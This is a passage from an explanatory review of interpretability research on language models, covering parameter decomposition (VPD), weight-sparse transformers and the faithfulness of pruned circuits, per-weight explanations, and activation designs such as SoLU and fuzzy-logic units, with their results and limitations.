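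The listed dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model in the experiment. The edited model can run without this network, but identifying which components matter on a new input means relying on it, and it is as opaque as the model itself.

### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The decomposition covered its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not the table that converts tokens to vectors and back. It allowed up to 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were still in use after the decomposition was trained. An average token needed 205 of these, or 2.1 percent.

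The table compares the model's loss under different masks. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model itself needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces present (Δ left out) | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
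| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88 percent of its training. This is still a respectable result for replacing every layer at once. The only similar figure the team found was 10 percent, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries in a single layer of GPT-4. The two models are too different for a close comparison.

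The adversary does far more damage when it searches for more steps. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the matrices to zero gives 67.2. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces severely damages the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. If a model has 100 unused circuits that each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down, their effects cancel. An adversary that removes only the 50 downward ones shifts the output by 0.5, although the model wasn't using any of them. To discourage this, the team made the adversary use the same mask settings on many texts when evaluating the decomposition, so that it would find systematic faults instead of noise in one text. The argument seems right, but nobody knows how strong the adversary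 should be, so for now a component can be called unimportant only relative to an adversary of a particular strength.

### Comparison with transcoders

At first, VPD seemed clearly better than transcoders because it damaged the model's predictions less for the same number of active parts, under all three of the team's ways of counting them. But VPD was trained on the final output that the test measured, while the transcoders were trained to match activations layer by layer.

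When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD lost its clear lead. One set of transcoders with 16 active entries per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders had always received the original model's activations as input. When transcoders of this type instead received the slightly wrong activations from replacing earlier layers, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Others that had trained on the wrong activations did badly on the right ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout, as one would hope from parts of the real weights.

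VPD pieces were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder entries. In the test, a language model had to pick out the one text on which a piece didn't matter from several on which it did. VPD did well only after the team ignored importance values below 0.1, which seems fair because doing so hardly changed the loss.

The evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting is mostly good. When VPD was run with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one above), while transcoders used nearly every entry they were given. In a second check, 57 percent of the entries in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of VPD's pieces. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because VPD's pieces vary so much between runs that many may have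 had no close match at all.

### Attention spread over several heads

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which controls how much information the current token receives from each earlier token. A head does this by comparing a query computed at the current token with a key computed at the earlier one. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, but a behaviour can be spread over several of them.

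VPD splits the query and key matrices into pieces that run across all the heads. Apart from an adjustment for distance, a head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x′)

Here x is the current token's activations and x′ is the earlier token's. The first factor is how strongly the query piece responds to x, the middle factor is how well the query and key pieces match in that head, and the last factor is how strongly the key piece responds to x′.

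In the model's second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to the previous token. Both pieces matter on nearly every token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Studying individual heads would have shown this behaviour only in fragments, whereas splitting the weights into components shows that it depends heavily on one part.

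The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and words like "and", which helps several heads find the most recent boundary in the text. Removing it to stop the model from attending to the previous token would therefore probably also affect how the model tracks brackets and lists.

Another query piece, for verbs such as "is" and "seems", pairs with a key piece for the word "it". Together they seem to detect phrases like "it is". But they often connect the verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so someone relying only on that description would predict their behaviour wrongly.

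### How six pieces can mislead

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that keeps this prediction. When they switched off all the others, six components were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry something like "female" from "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun.

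This explanation is satisfying but seriously incomplete. When the adversary could restore pieces outside the set, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the probability still dropped to 0.443. Many of the extra pieces presumably suppress other words the model might have predicted.

The team suspects that much of the earlier work on circuits has the same weakness, since researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything else in one fixed way. If so, very small circuits deserve suspicion, including those made of neurons or dictionary entries. The six pieces can still be useful for changing the model's behaviour, even if they don't explain it. Removing just one of them from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

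### Making every emoticon look surprised

The first editing experiment tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" leads to "o". The difficulty is that a colon usually has nothing to do with emoticons. The team found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its write direction:

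u_new = −α û_o

The vector û_o is the direction that raises the model's score for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this piece's reading, v · x, is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edited piece adds 6 times the "o" direction.

The team compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text close to emoticons, but more on text in general. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. But the manual edit needed no training examples of its own, and its effect is easy to describe.

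Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a task for which the model had convenient components. The test was also generous because it measured success only on tokens where the chosen component matters. It didn't count emoticons that this component misses and that one of the other five might handle.

### Removing German with one number

In August 2026, a Goodfire researcher tried a more demanding edit on the same model and decomposition, aiming to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher fine-tuned the model only by rescaling existing components, which could strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model had learned but couldn't add anything new.

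The first attempt rescaled 16 pieces that a ranking had linked to German. It needed little German text to work, but it often ruined the network's French, Spanish and Italian too. The researcher had accidentally set the training procedure to protect only English. The researcher could then explain the damage from the pieces' labels, because nearly all of them described foreign languages in general and only one described German alone.

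Rescaling that single piece worked better. About four German tokens were enough to find a multiplier that reduced German prediction to chance, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRAs that could change every decomposed matrix needed 32 tokens to do the same. The best multiplier was negative, so it reversed the piece's original effect. Prediction of French and Spanish barely changed, though nothing in the training protected those languages.

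The LoRAs did a lot of damage to those languages. Their ability to change more of the model doesn't fully explain this. A LoRA restricted to the matrix that contains the German piece still badly harmed French, Spanish and Italian. It needed less German text than the other LoRAs, but more than the single multiplier. The multiplier's advantage therefore seems to come from the piece itself.

The single multiplier also harmed the model's Italian. The texts on which the piece mattered suggested that it wasn't purely German, so its label was incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues had found other incomplete labels. The automatic labels left out the fact that some pieces respond to a token's position in the text, and a piece on the "princess" route that seemed to be about women also mattered in scientific writing. The German case is unusually useful because the rough label was good enough to improve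 the edit, and the part it left out predicted where the edit would do harm.

The figure of four tokens doesn't include training the decomposition, which took 400,000 steps of 64 passages with 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens, and some of that text was German. The researcher acknowledges that this is in a sense cheating. Many edits to the same model can share that training, but a single edit requires far less training with a LoRA. Nobody has yet compared the result with steering along a dictionary entry for German, which would have benefited from earlier training in a similar way.

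The edit also suppresses German more than it erases it, since restoring the one number it changed restores the model's German. During training, VPD tests its pieces with multipliers between 0 and 1, and this gives little evidence about what a negative multiplier will do. It is encouraging that the edit was so clean anyway, but it is one result for one language.

### Larger models and whole mechanisms

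The main doubt about VPD is whether it works on models that people use. *Weights Read and Write Features* tested it on single matrices from larger models. On an MLP matrix in Gemma 2 2B, VPD's pieces scored 0.20 on the odd-one-out test, the same as guessing, while the paper's own method scored 0.62. That method ties each piece to a feature in the activations, so that the two switch on together, and trains the pieces to reproduce their own matrix's output. VPD learns mainly from the model's final output, which is far from a matrix in the middle of a deep network. Also training VPD to reproduce the matrix's output helped but didn't close the gap.

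VPD might have done better with more tuning, since it is sensitive to its settings. The rival method produces clearer pieces in larger models, but gives less assurance that together they describe the computation accurately. It leaves out the requirement that the decomposition hold up when pieces are arbitrarily removed, because tests of that requirement gave mixed or negative results.

Another way to save computation is to look only for the components that process a chosen kind of text, as in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026). This would suit someone who only wants to remove German. But the search might not reveal what else the German component does, which one would need to know to foresee the harm to Italian.

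Even a perfect list of pieces would need more work, because each piece belongs to one matrix and most mechanisms use several. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces by looking for the shortest description of which groups the model uses. Each use of a group costs:

log₂ k + α r

Here k is the number of groups, r is the number of pieces in the group, and α sets the penalty on large groups. Pieces that nearly always matter together incur a smaller penalty when named as one group. The method counts pieces as mattering together only if they matter at the same token, so it can miss the link between a query piece at one token and the key piece it responds to at another. The team rarely used the groups in its own analysis.

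The pieces also interact in ways that the sum doesn't show. The outputs of the pieces in an MLP layer's first matrix add up before the neurons apply their activation function, so the effect of one piece can depend on which others are active. The team's graphs record how strongly one piece influenced another on a given text, but they don't give a rule for working out that influence on a different text.

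Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. When they repeated VPD from different random starting points, the best-matching components had an average similarity of 0.28, where identical components would score 1 and untrained ones score 0.01. The components' read and write directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5, but ordinary transcoders reached 0.61 to 0.81. They also note that saying real networks have mechanisms of this kind at all requires a philosophical commitment.

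## Training networks with few connections

Parameter decomposition looks for a good way to divide up the weights of a trained network. Another approach is to train a network that has few weights to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI in which nearly every weight is zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as having many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

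### Making connections scarce

In an ordinary network, spreading a concept over many neurons requires no extra weights, because every neuron already has a weight for every number in the residual stream. When the number of nonzero weights is limited, spreading a concept leaves fewer of them for other uses. Suppose one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and five later neurons use that information. Sending it through a single channel, meaning one of the numbers in the stream, takes six nonzero weights: one to write it and five to read it. Spreading it over ten channels takes sixty.

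The network also has less need to represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Gao and colleagues can widen it without allowing more nonzero weights, so neurons and channels are less scarce than in the toy models of superposition.

Sparse activations, by contrast, limit how often a feature is active but not what it connects to. A post from the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that the big advantage of sparse weights is being certain there are no interference weights. Interference weights are connections that exist only because two features' directions overlap, and they can make the features look as if they work together when they don't.

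The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code written by two versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next step still calculates an update for it, and a large enough update will place it among the entries that are kept. All weights are allowed to be nonzero at the start, and the allowed share usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

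Activations are also limited, but less strictly, with about a quarter of them nonzero. One table stays dense and records which tokens tend to follow a given token, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

### Cutting a model down to one task

To find out how a model performs a task, Gao and colleagues remove as many of its parts as they can while it still performs the task. They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. The removable parts, called nodes, are individual neurons, individual channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

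The pruning algorithm learns an on-off switch for every node by minimising:

loss = task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

The switch that keeps or removes a node has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Each removed node is fixed at its average activation over the training text, and the same nodes are removed for every prompt. The algorithm searches for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. The researchers also rescale the pruned model's output scores, though they say they are unsure whether this is principled.

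Circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. They were sufficient for the tasks, since they still worked when everything else in the model was fixed at its average. They were also necessary, in the sense that removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance.

### Closing a quotation mark

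The clearest circuit decides whether to end a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works as follows:

1. The token embeddings put single and double opening quotes in different channels of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
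3. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key. The query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and passes over the words in between.
4. The head's value comes from the second neuron, so it copies the type of quote to the final token. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value a single one.

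To check that the query is close to constant, the team fixed it at one value on all training text. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did. One node in this circuit also keeps its meaning outside the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this node as a good example and say that other nodes are less clean.

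A more complicated circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, so the model should fail on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should also make the model close a flat list twice.

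Both predictions were right for the full model, before any pruning. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. These correct predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had used to find it. But the team chose its three worked examples for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. In the bracket circuit, the team also removed some parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

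### What readability costs

For a network of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives smaller circuits and better predictions. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but they tended to do worse on another measure of readability, which is whether "on" and "off" are enough to explain a node's activation. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing each node's activation with one of two values, although the results were noisy. In the bracket circuit, one node has three meaningful levels, for being outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one. A very sparse circuit may therefore have fewer parts to name but need a longer description of each.

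The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and when zeros are scattered through a block, most of that work is wasted. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge a year later.

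They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They also ran hybrids, which begin a forward pass in one model and finish it in the other, and added a loss that penalises differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

The team changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from "double" to "single" and used the bridges to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar attempt to make it end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. The reported results cover only the intended changes, so they don't show whether the edits also affected other behavior.

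*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates an existing weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices instead of training a sparse model. This method used less than 1 percent of the data that the trained alternatives needed. The paper applies it to one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters.

### Whether the circuits belong to the model

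A search that can switch off any combination of nodes might build a circuit that the full model never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The original finding mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks about pronouns, though on a task about question marks only two of the three sparse models did. The circuits looked readable too. They then failed four checks of whether they matched the full model:

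- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about ten.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the person's name. The pruned circuit attends equally to every token, and gets away with it because the only values it kept are close to zero on everything except names.
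- **Changed roles.** One node separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.
- **New combinations.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him". Drori pruned only on sentences where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at Leo or by choosing the opposite of Mia's gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on Mia. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only the wrong rule.

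The last result is the most damaging, because an auditor using one of those circuits would wrongly predict that the model fails on an ordinary kind of sentence. It also shows how much can depend on chance, since the runs differed only in their random starting points and data order.

Drori found that pruning can make too few nodes look sufficient, because these models rescale the stream to a standard size before the final prediction. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer, in a stream of total size 20. After rescaling, the right answer gets 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning keeps just three of those nodes and the stream shrinks to 0.4, the right answer gets 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it isn't a complete fix.

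An important difference between the two studies is that Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought the average might have been more faithful, though it would have meant circuits of around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter under the post, apparently from Gao's team since they compare the result with "our experiments", wrote that they had generally found zeroing to give *larger* circuits. The commenter also praised the evidence that nodes behave differently after pruning.

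In another reply, a researcher on parameter decomposition reports similar problems in that field and recommends letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to restore. The six-piece explanation of "The princess lost" failed this test.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness, writing that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes values it had on other text instead of its average. Their necessity test helps only a little, because a node can matter to the full model but do a different job there than in the circuit. The bracket explanation is better supported, since it correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain and should be measured again with a stricter pruning method. Drori's results concern the pruning and do not show whether sparse training itself makes a network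 easier to understand.

### Describing one weight at a time

One way to avoid the pruning problem is to study a single weight in the unpruned network on all kinds of text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) does this for weights sampled from the MLP layers of four models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which generated up to 100 short Python functions, each a hypothesis about when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao's model, the best function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

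To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function is true. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restored the weight only where the function is false, which gives a second share, called the inverse:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

The "import" function had a recovery of 100 percent and an inverse of 0, so its score was 1. A function that is true everywhere would get the same score, but only because it never leaves the weight out. The method therefore rejects any function that is true on more than half of the text. A random guess can then score at most about 0.5, and the passing score is 0.75.

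The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

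The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, and an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17 to 35 percent. The last column is the most reliable. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the sparse model's share is about six times higher. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large individual effect on predictions passed. The dense models had hardly any such weights.

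Examining individual weights also reveals functions that a neuron's label does not cover. One neuron in Gao's model is active on numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights matter in different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs such as "whispered". Some of its input weights do respond to those verbs, but others suppress the neuron on "thought" and "believed", and several matter mainly at commas and full stops. A circuit pruned for one task would probably include only some of these functions. Even the parts of the tidy quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them.

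About 85 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao's model still failed the strictest test. Some may have several unrelated roles, but others may just be hard to describe with short Python functions, which can't express a concept like "refers to a person". One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could check only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also check the previous eight.

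A passing score shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. It also provides some evidence that local editing is possible, because most of the damage from deleting such a weight falls on text that matches its description. However, the damage is usually tiny. Deleting the "import" weight raised the average loss by only 0.0004, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether deleting several related weights would produce a useful edit.

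## Building layers from named logical operations

Sparse training makes a network easier to read by removing connections. Other researchers keep the connections and change what each neuron computes. In 2022, a team at Anthropic gave MLP neurons a new activation function, the softmax linear unit:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting disproportionately larger shares. Each number is then multiplied by its share. If four neurons receive 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first outputs about 3.5 and the others about 0.04 each. If the four represent a concept equally, at 1 each, they each output 0.25. A network therefore loses most of any signal spread evenly over several neurons.

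Raters who didn't know which model a neuron came from could quickly explain 60 percent of neurons in the new models, compared with 35 percent in ordinary ones. But the change alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra rescaling step fixed this, probably in part by amplifying the small activations that softmax had suppressed. The team suspected that those small activations carried other features, which would be even harder to find than in an ordinary model.

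Oskin's *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) lists several later designs. Bilinear layers drop the activation function and multiply pairs of weighted sums, so researchers can work out how inputs interact from the weights alone. Codebook models replace the numbers in the residual stream with entries from a small learned list. Backpack models represent each word as a weighted combination of "sense" vectors, which makes the effect of changing a vector more predictable. Oskin's own units also multiply two weighted sums, but first squeeze each sum into the range 0 to 1, so the product works like a logical operation.

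### Two detectors in every unit

An MLP layer of this kind computes two banks of detectors from its input x:

A = σ(W_a x)

B = σ(W_b x)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which Oskin treats as the degree to which a property is present. Each detector in A has a partner in B, and the layer combines them in two ways:

A and B: A × B

A and not B: A × (1 − B)

Suppose A detects "king" at 0.9 and B detects "France" at 0.8. Then "king and France" is 0.72 and "king and not France" is 0.18. The two always add up to A, and B determines how A is split between them. If A and B are exactly 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations.

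The design constrains what a unit detects, but the output weights can take any values, so a unit for "king and France" can add any vector to the residual stream. The layer has the same number of weights as the one it replaces.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* introduced these units, and *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) extended them to attention. There the two operations apply to a head's values, the information it copies from one position to another. The head's attention pattern is still computed in the usual way. Constraining the head's output as well, by tying it to the vocabulary, made heads add the same thing regardless of context.

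### Why pressure for decisive values fails

A detector that hovers around 0.5 is hard to interpret, so training adds a penalty of v(1 − v) for each detector value v. The penalty is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Averaged over many tokens, it equals:

E[v(1 − v)] = mean × (1 − mean) − variance

A detector that responds to the input by alternating between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A detector stuck at 1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, so its penalty is also 0, even though it is useless because it doesn't respond to the input.

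At a fixed mean, more variance lowers the penalty, so Oskin's description of it as a variance-minimiser isn't quite right. The penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A detector whose values are all above 0.5 can therefore get stuck at 1, where the sigmoid is so flat that training can hardly move it.

The remedy is a variance floor, a second penalty for detectors that vary too little:

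ReLU(1 − variance / 0.003)

The table applies both penalties, before weighting, to five imaginary detectors.

| Detector | Variance | Penalty for indecision | Penalty for low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stuck at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 on one token in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on one token in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.67 |

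Oskin points out that the floor does not penalise a detector that is active on 1 percent of tokens. But in the last row, a perfectly decisive detector avoids the penalty only if it is active on at least one token in about 330, and many useful concepts, such as a particular landmark, are much rarer than that. The penalty has a small weight, so training could still keep a detector for a rare concept, but the penalty favours common ones.

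### How readable the models became

Oskin trained one transformer for each design, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, on a single pass through a collection of web text. A detector counted as readable if more than half its values were within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance was at least 0.003. The last column of the table gives perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

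| Training | Readable MLP detectors | Readable attention detectors | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for indecision only | 2% | 20% | 240 |
| With the variance floor | 25% | 45% | 144 |
| With a learned mixture (explained below) | 78% | 50% | 143 |

Training became unstable when more than about half of an MLP layer consisted of logical units, so earlier versions used GELU, a common activation function, for the rest. To deal with this instability, the third version gives each unit a learned gate that mixes its logical operation with GELU. The gates started at about 90 percent logical, and a penalty discouraged the use of GELU.

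No unit became pure GELU, which Oskin takes as a sign that the model prefers logical operations. The run without that penalty suggests otherwise, since its average gate fell to 51 percent. Even in the most readable model, only a fifth of the units were more than 90 percent logical, though these and the mostly logical units did most of the computation. The 78 percent figure is also unstable, because many detectors are just above the variance threshold and the count can swing by tens of percentage points during training. The average share of values near 0 or 1 was steadier, at about 90 percent.

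Oskin reports that these models matched a conventional one on perplexity and LAMBADA and did slightly better on grammar. Oskin provided better evidence in September with eight training runs of a version that had no GELU units. All eight succeeded, with perplexities of 19.2 to 19.4 on held-out text, while five of eight conventional runs succeeded, with perplexities of 19.0 to 19.7. An extra training objective had removed the instability by controlling how closely each layer's activations line up with the final prediction, though nobody has yet explained why it works.

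### Concepts without names

A readable detector in this sense is decisive and responsive, but a person may still be unable to say what it is for. Oskin translated the MLP units' outputs into words and found that 39 percent of the units fitted a recognisable category. The share rose to 65 percent with a translation learned separately for each layer. The remaining third had no clear name under either method.

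The learned translation did reveal some intermediate steps. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicts "worst". About halfway through the network, the MLP output translated to "opposite". "Worst" ranked first only in the last few layers.

Simple properties of the text tended to have their own units. One unit detected line breaks perfectly, and single units for digits and punctuation did about as well as the best combination of all the "A and B" units in their layer. Abstract concepts were spread across more units. One pattern for clause and sentence boundaries, with words such as "But", "If" and "When", involved 21 units, none of which could reproduce it alone.

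As in the first models with logical units, removing any one "A and B" unit had almost no effect, although removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65. In the first layer, removing one unit mattered little mostly because the units duplicated each other, and four directions restored 95 percent of their effect. Near the end of the network, restoring that much took about 256 directions. Concepts therefore don't each get their own unit, even when every unit has a logical form.

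The most active patterns were also a poor guide to what influenced the prediction. In each layer, one pattern accounted for at least 74 percent of the variation in these units' output, but restoring only that pattern in one late layer recovered less than 4 percent of the lost performance.

### Editing a unit

To test local editing, Oskin added a word's direction to a unit's output weights, which makes the model favour that word whenever the unit is active. Oskin adjusted the strength of each edit so that all had the same intended effect, then measured how much the predictions changed at positions where the unit was inactive.

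In the first three layers, the logical units' off-target effect was only 1.4 times smaller than that of conventional neurons. It was 184 times smaller in layers seven to nine and 52 times smaller in the last three. Decisive units did best, because a unit whose output is almost exactly zero adds almost nothing. Units with nameable outputs did slightly worse than the others, so a clear name alone is not a good reason to choose a unit for editing.

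These ratios exclude positions where the unit is active. Over all positions, the total change was only about 1.4 times smaller than in the conventional model. The edits are local in that their effects stay where the unit is active, which helps only if the unit is active in the right places. In September, using three logical models and two conventional ones, Oskin found smaller ratios, of five to twenty.

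Oskin edited a unit to detect texts containing both "king" and "France". The direction for each word was the average difference between activations in texts with the word and texts without it. Oskin put one direction into the unit's A detector and the other into its B detector. The unit's "A and B" output then reached 0.35 in texts with both words and was zero in texts with only one or neither.

### How much the logic contributes

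In July, Oskin argued that a conventional neuron can't express such an edit because it has only one weighted sum. But a neuron can detect a conjunction with a threshold. If "king" and "France" each add 1 and the neuron subtracts 1.5, ReLU gives 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

Oskin corrected this in September with a harder test. The edit had to make the model favour a chosen word at one token, but only if another token had appeared in the previous 48. The edit also installed an attention head to carry that information forward. It succeeded in 31 of 90 attempts in the logical model and 28 of 90 in a conventional model with a raised threshold. The conventional edit depended more sharply on the earlier token. The second detector mainly helped keep the edit from affecting unrelated positions.

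The logical structure doesn't seem to explain the readable inputs either. Oskin tried to predict from a unit's weights which tokens activate it most, then compared the prediction with the unit's actual behaviour. In the table, 0 means agreement no better than chance. Measurement noise limits agreement to about 70 percent for GELU and 80 percent for the sigmoid.

| Activation | Agreement on the top 8 tokens | Agreement on the top 256 tokens |
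|---|---|---|
| GELU | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Softplus | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Logical units | 78.8% | 82.8% |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. Like the sigmoid, it always gives a larger output for a larger input. GELU's output, however, falls as the input rises towards about −0.75, and about 60 percent of the inputs in the conventional model were below that value. In that range, a token that matches the neuron's weights better can activate it less. Replacing GELU with a plain sigmoid fixes this without any logical operations.

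The sigmoid also makes it harder to install a new association. This edit needs a unit that outputs zero except on the chosen token, but a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the edit makes the model favor the new word everywhere. With the best repairs Oskin tried, 33 percent of these edits passed in the logical model and 75 percent in the conventional one. Without repairs, none passed in the logical model.

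### Reuse against independence

The logical models still spread concepts over many units, so Oskin added a penalty for units that are active together, measured as the average squared correlation between pairs of detectors in a layer. The reasoning is that a shared feature, such as one for royalty, has to be active along with both "king" and "queen", so penalising joint activity discourages sharing.

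At the strongest setting, the average number of units that read a given concept fell from 21 to 1.4, while perplexity hardly changed. The number of ingredients needed to describe a unit's input rose from 2 to 15, because each unit now had to assemble its concept itself.

The penalty made concepts much easier to address. Before, changing a concept meant editing a group of units that were active together, and the median group had 562 units. With the penalty, the same concept was on a single unit. Off-target changes were also far smaller and no longer grew with the strength of the edit. However, the share of readable MLP detectors fell from about 78 to 62 percent.

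Oskin also traced why a model continues "The cat is much bigger" with "than". A conventional model spread the prediction over about 1,200 effective contributors, the logical model over 31, and the logical model with the new penalty over 15. Those 15 included units that respond to "longer" and "more", and an attention head that reads "bigger". But many contributions cancel, so the size of the gap depends on the counting method. When Oskin later counted the components needed to reach 90 percent of the net total, the median was 53 for a conventional model and 36 for a logical one.

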